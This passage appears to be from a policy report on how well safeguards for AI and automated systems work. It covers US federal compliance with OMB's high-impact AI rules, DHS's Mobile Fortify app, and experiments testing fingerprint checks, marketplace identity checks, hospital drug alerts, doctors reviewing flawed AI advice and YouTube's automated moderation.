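The US government has a similar rule for its own AI, but with a date after which agencies must comply or stop. It comes from memorandum M-25-21, by the director of OMB, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. For each high-impact use of AI, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions
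2. complete an impact assessment, which someone who did not develop the AI reviews and the official accepting the risk signs
3. monitor the AI for poor performance and harmful effects
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm
6. give the people affected a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

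Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. Limited pilots that meet the conditions described earlier are exempt, as are the intelligence agencies. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and review the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

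Such exceptions can make sense. Vought gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act before a person could approve the action, so requiring approval would make people less safe. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person whom an agency misidentifies cannot use it to demand the review that it tells the agency to provide.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the latest government-wide count. In the inventories for 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than the year before. They classed 445 of these, or about 12%, as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. However, agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, so they could still have closed many of the gaps before the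 deadline.

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every AI use that fell short of the requirements. The VA had filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory still listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. There was no information about appeals for the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses.

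Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may have slowed the paperwork. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, since agencies had known the deadline for a year. Many of the practices also resembled ones the Biden administration had introduced in March 2024. The shutdown doesn't explain why an agency would keep using a tool whose safeguards it had not finished.

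### Mobile Fortify

One of these tools was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses to identify people. An officer photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), also part of DHS, whose software compares them with government records and returns possible matches, with names and other details.

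In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE explains that officers in the field often have little information and would otherwise have to search several separate systems. Fast identification could sometimes help the person being identified too, for example if a correct match shows that they are in the country lawfully. But a wrong match could lead officers to detain someone they would otherwise have let go.

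ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, less than seven weeks after OMB issued its memorandum. In February, DHS had prepared a privacy threshold analysis, an early screening for privacy problems. The public learned of the app in June from a 404 Media report. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, officers were told in a leaked email to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee later said in a fact sheet that ICE had deployed a beta, or unfinished test, version of the app.

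When DHS published its inventory in January 2026, officers had been using the app for eight months. The entry classed it as deployed and high-impact, and gave the status of each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | In progress |
| Impact assessment | In progress |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring | Protocols in development |
| Operator training | In development |
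| Fail-safe | In progress |
| Appeal process | In progress |
| User feedback | In progress |

ICE wrote in the "potential impacts" field that it would identify the impacts during the impact assessment. It had therefore started using the app before it had finished working out whom the app might harm and how. Agencies had until April to document their safeguards, but the memorandum also required them to complete an impact assessment before deploying high-impact AI. ICE's best defence is that the one-year grace period covered both requirements, though that is a generous reading for an app that went into use after the rule came out.

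Two agencies also shared responsibility for the app. ICE stated that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching software, which CBP owned. Each agency had its own entry for the app, and FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that both entries classed it as high-impact. CBP was better able to test the software's accuracy, but only ICE could find out how well the app worked on photos its officers took in the street and what they did when it returned a name.

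DHS did have a written limit on how officers could use a match. In November 2025 a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, quoted the most recent known DHS policy, which barred officers from using face recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement. The coalition accused ICE of treating the app's results as a definitive answer on a person's immigration status. If that was true, officers were relying on the software for a judgement that the policy reserved for them. However, the coalition opposes the app, and its letter does not establish how often this happened.

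DHS missed the April 3 deadline for an update. It posted one in July that filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Mobile Fortify was still deployed and high-impact. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) dates the update to June 12 and quotes the new entry on monitoring: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gave no monitoring results or performance rate.

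An outsider therefore cannot tell whether ICE finished the work before April 3 or used a non-compliant app for weeks afterwards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights advocacy group, raised the same question about all the DHS uses whose safeguards had been blank or incomplete.

The monitoring entry also doesn't include how often the app names the wrong person, and the public has no figures on the quality of the safeguards. Both affect how much harm the app causes. In a hypothetical case where officers scan 100,000 people and the app returns a wrong match for 0.5% of them, 500 people are misidentified. If officers check each match against other evidence, most of the 500 may lose only a few minutes. Without such a check or a quick way to appeal, some could spend days in detention.

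DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about either version of the inventory before publication, so its position is known mainly from the entries. In them, DHS maintains that the app speeds up identification and that the monitoring is sufficient. In October 2026, an ICE spokesperson who was asked about a different contract said the agency's use of AI was subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements.

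While these questions were open, DHS was preparing to let more people use face recognition. Cox reported in June that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app for checking immigration status (*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, 2026). Anderson described a DHS document on issuing immigration agents' face-recognition technology to local police (*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026). Wider access raises the number of cases in the earlier harm formula. It also adds many new users to train and more places where a wrongly identified person might have to complain.

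### Closing a gap on paper

An agency's compliance rate can rise even if it adds no safeguards. Suppose an agency has ten deployed high-impact uses, and four have every required safeguard, so its compliance rate is 40%. It then reclassifies three of the other six as not high-impact and two as pilots, and retires the last. The rate is now 100% because the four uses still counted all comply, but the agency still uses five of the six tools that lacked a required safeguard.

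In the Department of Homeland Security's July update, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reclassified an identity app for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". CBP gave no reason and deleted the information it had previously entered about safeguards. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because CBP had apparently done the work on safeguards and then removed the evidence.

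ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status, although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". A real return to pilot status would mean limiting the tool's use. ICE may have done this, but it gave no explanation. The change was not a good reason to delete the fields, because even a pilot must follow the minimum practices where practicable.

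DHS also retired some tools, which removes a risk more reliably than relabeling them does. ICE stopped using its "Hurricane Score". Since 2019, the score had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that it had deployed only in January 2026.

Agencies can have good reasons to reclassify a tool. An unsure official may label it high-impact at first and later learn that its output has little influence on decisions. Agencies may also put general-purpose software in the category, as seems to have happened at the Department of Energy, which downgraded two Microsoft Copilot tools at one of its laboratories. Applying all seven practices to an office assistant would take reviewers' time away from riskier systems. Agencies can also make the opposite mistake. VA did not class its chat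 tools as high-impact, even though clinicians used them for medical notes.

Most disputes are about whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. For most of the 46, it reasoned that the tool only supported a decision that people made. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants so that immigration officers can find people. DHS argues that ELITE supplies only addresses, which officers check before they act. But an address can determine which home officers go to, and a wrong one could send them to a stranger's.

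In an analysis of the 2024 inventory, when a similar test applied, Just Security argued that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one. It found that DHS often seemed to treat a tool as harmless to people's rights once a human reviewed its output. But under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If the promise of human review is enough to take a tool out of the category, an agency can deploy it with that safeguard only partly built, because it no longer has to show that the reviewers are trained or have time to disagree with the software.

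The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how hard it can be to judge a reclassification from outside. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found only two high-impact uses among nearly 450, compared with 23% of the inventory at DHS and 59% at VA. In 2024, HHS listed a tool that would recommend which reports about the safety of children released from its care staff should read first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS determined that this use was not high-impact. The lower classification is probably right if the tool no longer ranks the reports, but if only the description changed, the tool could still rank a child's safety report too low, with fewer safeguards to catch the mistake.

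Downgrades are the exception across the government. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained the label for the first time. In July, DHS also upgraded one tool, a screening aid at the Transportation Security Administration, and described its safeguards. Even a few downgrades can matter a great deal if they involve powerful tools, and nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department.

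Agencies could also use waivers to close a gap on paper without finishing the safeguard, though they had hardly used them by April 2026. The Department of Energy had one, for the independent review of a document-search tool that it did not even class as high-impact. A new DHS directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Bowman objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" (quoted in Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*).

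The directive requires waivers to be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so DHS should still have to justify each waiver of the seven minimum practices in writing and report it to OMB. The department's own additional rules are less protected. According to Bowman, the officer can lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

### What self-reported registers leave out

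In February 2026, Congress's auditors at GAO found that the DHS inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. Part of the disagreement is about what a register is for. An agency can complete a required field by writing "in progress", even though the safeguard is unfinished. An entry of "sufficient" also fills the field but doesn't help a reader judge the app's risks.

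Registers also omit systems. An audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 uses of AI that were on the department's internal list but not its public one, with no formal justification for leaving them out. Other entries are updated late. In July 2026 ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as in use since June 2025, although the tool's previous entry had listed it as not yet deployed. Registers can also include systems that are not AI. GAO checked the two cybersecurity entries in the DHS inventory and found that one was not AI.

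Even in an accurate list, the number of entries does not show how many people the systems affect. An app that officers use on thousands of strangers is one entry, and so is a tool that five analysts use to search old reports. The share of entries with complete safeguards therefore cannot be converted into a share of people protected. Separate entries can also obscure how systems work together. Biometric Update pointed out that no description in the DHS inventory shows how Mobile Fortify's matches pass into other databases and affect later decisions about travel or enforcement. A person could be cleared in the street and still have trouble at an airport months later, and no single entry would show why.

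An agency has little to gain from admitting that it has no appeal process, so ICE's answer of "in progress" in January is fairly strong evidence of a gap. Its later claim that monitoring was sufficient is weaker evidence that the gap had closed, because the agency had a deadline to meet and gave no results. The NHS figures are also mostly admissions, which makes the low rate of compliance believable. A blank field is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be missing or merely unrecorded. The same problem affects counts of the safeguards companies publish for AI agents.

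Registers are most useful when outsiders can compare one version with the next. Reporters noticed the deleted licence-plate fields because they could look up what ICE had written in January. Agencies could make such checks easier by publishing a dated reason for every change of status. For a tool like Mobile Fortify, they could also report how many people officers had scanned, how many matches turned out to be wrong and how many people had appealed. If the appeal process had received no appeals after 100,000 scans, outsiders could see that and ask whether the people scanned knew it existed.

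## Experiments and deliberate tests

When an agency says its monitoring is sufficient, outsiders can sometimes test that claim by trying the safeguard themselves. Investigators can apply for benefits under invented names, and hospitals can enter dangerous prescriptions for fictitious patients. Researchers can also introduce a check in some places before others and compare the results. Most of the tests below involve fingerprints, official records or rule-based alerts, and only the experiments on human reviewers involve AI-written output.

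### Fingerprint checks for food rations

India's largest welfare programme provides subsidised grain through local ration shops. Some of the grain never reaches the people it is meant for, often because shopkeepers sell it elsewhere, a problem economists call leakage. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began giving shopkeepers devices that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. Before that, a household needed only its ration card.

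*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies the change. Across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, the state introduced the devices early in 87 chosen at random and later in the other 45. Because the order was random, later differences between the two groups probably came from the devices. A 2020 working paper on the same experiment reports the separate effects on leakage, effort and exclusion.

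The fingerprint check did not measurably reduce leakage by itself. A fingerprint can show that somebody from the household came to the shop, but not how much grain the shopkeeper handed over, so a dishonest shopkeeper could still record 25 kilos and hand over 23.

The average household's cost of collecting rations, including travel and time, rose by about 17%, or 7 rupees. That is a small sum, but households got nothing in return while leakage stayed the same.

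The average household did not lose a significant amount of grain. But nearly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the change, and the value of what they received fell by 10%. Averaged over all households, that is a loss of only about 2%, which a survey could easily fail to detect. Looking only at the average would therefore miss the wrongful exclusion among households the new check was least ready to serve.

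If a fingerprint failed, a household could in principle use a one-time passcode sent to its registered mobile phone, and shopkeepers could record some exceptions by hand. Shops with poor connections could run the device offline. But households without a phone could not use the passcode, and handwritten exceptions depended on the shopkeepers, whose dishonesty the reform was supposed to prevent.

The larger effects came in July 2017, when the state began using the devices' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a shop should have had grain left over according to the records, the state sent less. The state assumed that the leftover grain was still in the shop. A shopkeeper who had already sold it, or whose records were wrong, had too little for everyone and could pass the shortage on to customers.

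Leakage fell sharply in this period, but more people went without rations. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point over the whole course of the reforms.

The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues argued in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the researchers' public summaries gave the impression of experimental evidence that leakage had fallen, when the study had none. They have a good point about the design, because the randomised comparison found no fall in leakage. Leakage fell after a policy that the state applied in both groups of sub-districts, so the evidence for the fall is mainly a before-and-after comparison, and something else could have changed at the same time. The same caution applies to the exclusion that followed the policy, but not to the 10% loss among unlinked households,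 which comes from the randomised comparison.

The experiment is good evidence that a check can hurt people when some of its supporting infrastructure is missing, here the links between identity numbers and ration cards. But it compared the new check only with the old ration card. No sub-district had a finished version of the check, with every household linked and a fallback that worked for everyone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm better preparation would have prevented.

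### Invented applicants on HealthCare.gov

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether ineligible people could get help, whereas the main danger in Jharkhand was refusing people who were entitled to it. GAO applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of people it had made up. In the first round, for 2014, the federal marketplace approved 11 of 12 fictitious applicants. Rounds for 2015 and 2016 had similar results, and nearly all of the fictitious applicants stayed insured even though GAO sent fake documents or none.

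The poor results in 2014 are not surprising, since HealthCare.gov could not yet resolve most of the inconsistencies it found. That explanation no longer applied a decade later, when GAO ran a new round of tests. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, gives preliminary results. In October 2024, GAO submitted four applications with Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The marketplace approved all four and paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them in November and December.

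For 2025, GAO used 20 invented applicants, including the original four. It gave up on one when the insurance broker stopped replying. The marketplace approved the other 19 but later cancelled coverage for one because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship. The remaining 18 still had insurance in September 2025, and their subsidies totaled more than $10,000 a month.

In the four cases from 2024, applicants got past the checks in two ways. Two used the website and failed its online identity check, as they should have, but the marketplace then accepted fake identity documents that GAO had made with publicly available materials. The other two applied by phone through brokers, whose software flagged their Social Security numbers as unverified. CMS had begun that month to require verifiable numbers on applications from brokers, but the brokers got the applications through by phoning the marketplace's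 call centre without the applicants on the line.

In both routes the automated check worked and the fallback let the fake applicant in. A fallback is necessary because a genuine applicant's official record may contain a misspelt name or a wrong digit. But someone with a false identity will also fail the automated check and be sent to the fallback. If the fallback is easier to pass than the main check, the main check mostly just diverts fraudsters to an easier route.

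Some of the approvals followed the rule that lets people stay insured while they gather documents. GAO applied so late in 2024 that its deadlines for sending them fell after the end of the year. The rule does not explain every approval, though. In one case, the marketplace told GAO it had confirmed an applicant's income from documents GAO had sent, but GAO had sent none. In another, it never asked for proof of citizenship or income.

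Bagdoyan said the results cannot be generalised to everyone who enrols, because GAO chose how to apply and submitted only 20 applications. The test is good evidence that invented people can get through by several routes, but not of how many real fraudsters do. Possible signs of fraud appear in the 2023 enrolment data, in which about 29,000 Social Security numbers, or 0.21% of those that received the subsidy, had more than a year's worth of subsidised insurance for that year. One number had over 71 years of insurance across more than 125 policies. The 0.21% share is small compared with GAO's success rate, but it would not include a fraudster who used each false number only once.

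GAO also could not find evidence that enrollees had reconciled more than $21 billion of the 2023 subsidies on their tax returns, as the law requires. This was about 32% of the subsidies paid for people who had given a Social Security number. Many of these enrollees may have been entitled to the money but not filed the right form.

Because every applicant was fake, GAO could count only how many fake applications were accepted, so a marketplace that refused everyone would have got a perfect score. CMS told GAO that it deliberately does not block a new application that uses an already enrolled number, because the second applicant may be the number's real owner and the first a thief. A stricter rule would probably have stopped some false applications but also shut out some victims of identity theft. To compare the two errors, GAO would need to submit a matching set of genuine applicants with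 messy records and count the refusals.

Lotven (2025) reported in *House GOP Pounces On GAO Fraud Findings* that House Republicans took the findings as proof that Congress should let enhanced subsidies expire, while AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, replied that the data predated recent fixes. AHIP's reply fits the 2023 and 2024 enrolment data better than it fits the 18 invented people who still had insurance in September 2025.

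GAO had not finished this work by July 2026. That month, its *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) examined a related problem, brokers who enrol people or switch their plans without permission in order to earn commission. In July 2024 CMS began requiring a three-way call between the customer, the new broker and the call centre before that broker could take over an enrolment. GAO found that people did not always use the procedure and that CMS did little to verify the customer's identity on the call. Complaints tied to confirmed cases more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Three state marketplaces that GAO examined had stronger controls, such as sending the customer a one-time passcode. The health department agreed with GAO's recommendation to strengthen its own controls, but CMS had not yet decided how.

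### Dangerous prescriptions for invented patients

Hospitals can test their medication alerts in a similar way. Since 2009, the Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that rates hospital safety, has offered a tool for this. A hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into the record system it actually uses, with their ages, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. Prescribers then order drugs that would be unsafe for these patients and write down any warnings they see. The score is the share of orders that produce the right warning. The hospital runs the test itself, but Leapfrog varies the questions to make cheating harder.

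Doctors' opinions of their software are a poor substitute for such a test, as the unnoticed loss of the thyroid reminder in Boston suggests. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared test scores at 112 hospitals with a survey of their physicians. The scores ranged from 30% to 97%, yet a one-point improvement in a physician's rating of the system, on a five-point scale, was associated with a test score only 1.1 percentage points higher. Few of the invited clinicians answered the survey, so the true link could be stronger, but doctors could still be satisfied with a system that is missing many alerts.

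The average score rose slowly, from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018 (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020, *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*). Recent scores average about 75%, so a typical hospital's system still misses about a quarter of the dangerous orders in the test.

Hospitals usually buy the rules behind their alerts from a company that maintains a drug database. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested one such database, Medi-Span, before any hospital had adapted it and with every alert switched on. They compared its results with the scores of hospitals that used the same database. The table gives some of the results for 2018.

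| Type of dangerous order | Database with everything on | Average hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |
| Two drugs that interact | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |

The product the hospitals had bought included most of the missing protections, but they did not reach the doctors. Hospitals can choose how severe a drug interaction must be, or how far a dose must exceed the recommended maximum, before a warning appears. They can also turn off warnings for whole classes of drugs. Each choice may be sensible, since doctors who see too many alerts stop reading them. But after enough of these choices, a doctor may have little idea which dangers the system still checks for.

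Other alerts fail because the patient's record is incomplete. The database can warn that a drug would harm a fetus, but only if the record shows that the patient is pregnant, and most hospitals have trouble keeping that information accurate. The alert may be switched on and work perfectly in a demonstration, yet not appear for a pregnant patient whose chart is out of date.

The choice of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores once Co and colleagues had allowed for the hospitals' size and other characteristics. In the more recent 2024 test, scores also varied widely within groups of hospitals that used the same record system and drug database. They ranged from 69% to 93% in one group of 17 hospitals and from 26% to 89% in another group of 16. A government certificate for the software would have applied equally to the best and worst hospitals in each group, because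 certifiers examine the product before a hospital adapts it.

Hospitals did much better than the database at catching drugs given by the wrong route. Some had removed the dangerous option from the menu. For example, doctors could order vincristine, a cancer drug that can kill if injected into the spine, only for injection into a vein. That protection does not depend on anyone reading a warning, and it resembles the VA's old record system, which rejected invalid orders.

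Two of the five researchers worked for Medi-Span's owner, which has an interest in blaming hospitals rather than its product for low scores, although the researchers did publish the product's weak result on routes. The comparison may also make the hospitals look somewhat worse than they are, because nobody could practise medicine with every possible alert switched on. The gap between 94% and 65.7% includes alerts that hospitals were right to turn off as well as ones they did not know they had lost.

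A missed alert also does not always lead to an injury, since a pharmacist or nurse may catch the mistake. An earlier study by Leung and colleagues found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every five-point increase in the score. If that relationship held from 65.7% to 94%, injuries would fall by about 96%, which is hard to believe. Hospitals with high scores probably do other things well too.

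Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets a fairly low standard. A hospital must enter at least 85% of its inpatient drug orders through its computerized ordering system, and the system must warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. If errors are equally likely in every order, a hospital could meet both requirements yet receive warnings about only 51% of these errors (0.85 × 0.6). Patients might reasonably expect a hospital that meets the standard to be warned about more of them.

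### Human reviewers and planted errors

Many procedures for using AI rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Researchers can test whether people do this by planting errors in the AI's output and counting how many go unnoticed.

In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources, and all had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

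Doctors given flawed recommendations scored lower than those given sound ones, which suggests that they did not catch every error. They averaged 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If the doctors in that group did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). If every planted error would have led to a wrong diagnosis without a doctor's judgement, the doctors prevented about 68% of the preventable harm. That is a rough estimate of effectiveness, d in the earlier formula, for this one task.

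A reviewer with an effectiveness of 0.68 is well worth having. But if an agency's plans assumed 0.9, about a third of the harm would remain instead of the expected tenth, even if the reviewer saw every case. Naming a reviewer in a procedure guarantees, at best, that the reviewer sees the cases. The reviewer's effectiveness depends on how much time they have and whether there is anything to check the output against.

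The doctors in the trial made diagnoses with optional AI advice. Signing off a finished draft is a different job and may be harder to do well. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and more than a third of the faulty drafts were sent unchanged. This task is closer to how VA clinicians use chat tools for notes, though the study was small and did not randomly assign doctors to work with and without drafts.

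Neither study reproduces ordinary work. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, whereas the research that VA's inspectors cited found made-up content only 1.5% of the time. Doctors may become suspicious when errors are that frequent and stop looking when they are rare, so detection could be worse in practice. It could also be better, because a doctor with a real patient can ask another question and has more reason to be careful. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters less here than in a test of accuracy that AI companies have replaced ChatGPT-4o with much better models.

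The trial also had no group in which the AI's recommendations went to patients without a doctor's review, so while it shows that reviewers let errors through, it cannot show that relying on them is worse than having no reviewer.

### What the comparisons can prove

The four tests differ most in what the researchers varied, which limits what each can say about cause.

| Test | What differed between the groups | What the researchers measured | Main result |
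|---|---|---|---|
| Ration shops in Jharkhand | Whether shops had fingerprint checks yet | Grain received, leakage and cost of collecting | Unlinked households received 10% less |
| GAO's invented applicants, 2025 | No comparison group | Whether fake applicants stayed insured | 18 of 20 did |
| Simulated prescriptions, 2018 | Whether hospitals had adapted the drug database | Whether the right warning appeared | 94% before adaptation, 65.7% after |
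| Planted errors in AI advice | Whether the advice contained errors | Quality of diagnosis | 84.9% with sound advice, 73.3% with flawed advice |

The Jharkhand study is the strongest evidence that an incomplete safeguard can cause harm, because the researchers measured what people received and the people who got the check first were chosen at random. The safeguard itself caused the harm by refusing or discouraging entitled people, and the intended benefit did not appear, so unlinked households were better off with the old ration card. In the earlier formula, w was above zero and d was close to zero.

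GAO's test and the simulated prescriptions found gaps in safeguards, and an agency could repeat both tests every month at little cost. But a hospital whose alerts catch 65.7% of dangerous orders is probably still safer than one with no alerts, unless its doctors prescribe much less carefully because they expect a warning, and the simulation did not measure how carefully they prescribe.

None of these studies varied what people believed about a safeguard while keeping the safeguard the same. That comparison is needed to test false assurance, the main reason to think a partly built safeguard could be worse than an obviously missing one.

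Suppose a government had many benefits offices like the invented one and randomly assigned each to one of four arrangements. In the first, there are no video calls, and the manual states this. In the second, interviewers can call 30% of rejected applicants, and managers know that figure. The third has the same number of interviewers, but its manual promises everybody a call. The fourth makes the same promise and has enough interviewers to keep it. The government would then count the genuine applicants who went unpaid and the fraudsters who were paid under each arrangement.

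If offices with the false promise did worse than those with no calls, the partly built safeguard would be worse than nothing. Interviewers in the second and third arrangements could make the same number of calls, so comparing the two would show how much of the harm came from the false belief. The researchers would also have to let the offices decide how many applicants to send through the software and whether to keep their counters open, because those decisions are the behaviour they are trying to measure.

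No government should write a false manual for an experiment, and it may not need to, because agencies often open with too few staff anyway and introduce new systems one region at a time, as Jharkhand did. Researchers could randomise when each office starts receiving a weekly report of its real coverage. Offices still waiting for the report would be no worse off than they are now.

A laboratory version would be cheaper. Researchers could give reviewers AI output with planted errors and tell half the reviewers that a second person will check everything afterwards. If reviewers truly detected 70% of errors without being told this and 60% when told, the researchers would need about 350 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each reviewer judged several cases, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. In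 the Pakistan trial, 22 doctors made a total of 66 judgements of flawed recommendations.

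## Content moderation: platform records and field tests

Large online platforms apply their safeguards to millions of cases, far more than any experiment could. Some publish how many posts they removed and how many of those removals they reversed. Users' complaints, court judgments and letters to Congress provide some of the information missing from those figures.

### Five linked steps

When a platform handles harmful material properly, five things happen:

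1. Software or a user flags a post.
2. A trained reviewer looks at it and decides whether it breaks the rules.
3. The platform tells the person who posted it what it has done and why.
4. That person can appeal, and somebody looks again.
5. If the post appears to show a serious crime, the platform reports it to the authorities.

Software finds harmful posts in two main ways. It uses hash matching to find copies of known material. A person views and classifies a file once, and software converts it into a string of numbers and letters, called a hash, that identifies the file like a fingerprint. The platform then compares the hashes of new uploads with its list of known hashes. Platforms use machine learning for material nobody has classified before, estimating from past examples whether a post breaks the rules.

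YouTube is an example of how flagging, review, notice and appeal should connect. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, YouTube acts on a user-flagged video only after a reviewer has checked it. If YouTube closes an account, it emails the owner the reason, and the owner can appeal.

A weak step in moderation makes the later steps harder. Someone who doesn't know which post was judged to break the rules can hardly contest the decision. If nobody at the platform has looked at a file before reporting it, the police may have to look at it themselves, and in the United States they may need a warrant first.

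### When YouTube's reviewers went home

In early 2020, YouTube had far fewer reviewers at work because it let them stay safely at home during the pandemic. Its software has changed since, but few platforms have described the effects of a shortage of human reviewers as openly.

Normally, YouTube's software flagged videos and people decided what to do with many of them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. Their decisions also trained the software. With fewer reviewers during the pandemic, the company could flag less and leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos that nobody had checked. It chose to remove more, saying that protecting viewers was its top priority.

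| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020) and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and the appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The real contrast may be a little larger than the table shows, because YouTube had begun to rely more on its software before the first quarter ended. People may also have uploaded different kinds of videos during lockdown.

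YouTube accepted the most errors where it thought a missed video would do the most harm. Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

The number of wrong removals is hard to estimate from these figures. The 161,000 reinstated videos were only 1.4% of all those removed, but people appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. The software was wrong about roughly half of the videos that people appealed. If it had been wrong about half of all the videos it removed, it would have made more than five million mistakes. That is almost certainly too high, since people who broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but 1.4% is probably too low, because many people with a good case don't appeal. YouTube could have got a much better estimate by having reviewers check 1,000 randomly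 chosen removals, which would have given the error rate to within about three percentage points.

YouTube also adjusted its penalties and appeals to allow for the missing reviewers. It normally gives a channel a "strike" for breaking the rules, and three strikes can close the channel. During this period, it mostly gave no strike for a video that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It expected more appeals and assigned extra resources to them. A creator could still lose a video, and perhaps its income, but was less likely to lose the whole channel because of a software mistake.

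Fewer strikes may also have led to fewer appeals, which is another reason not to treat the appeal figures as an error rate. Search Engine Journal reported that by September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, had told the Financial Times that human moderators were again vetting potentially harmful videos.

### Bans and appeals at Meta

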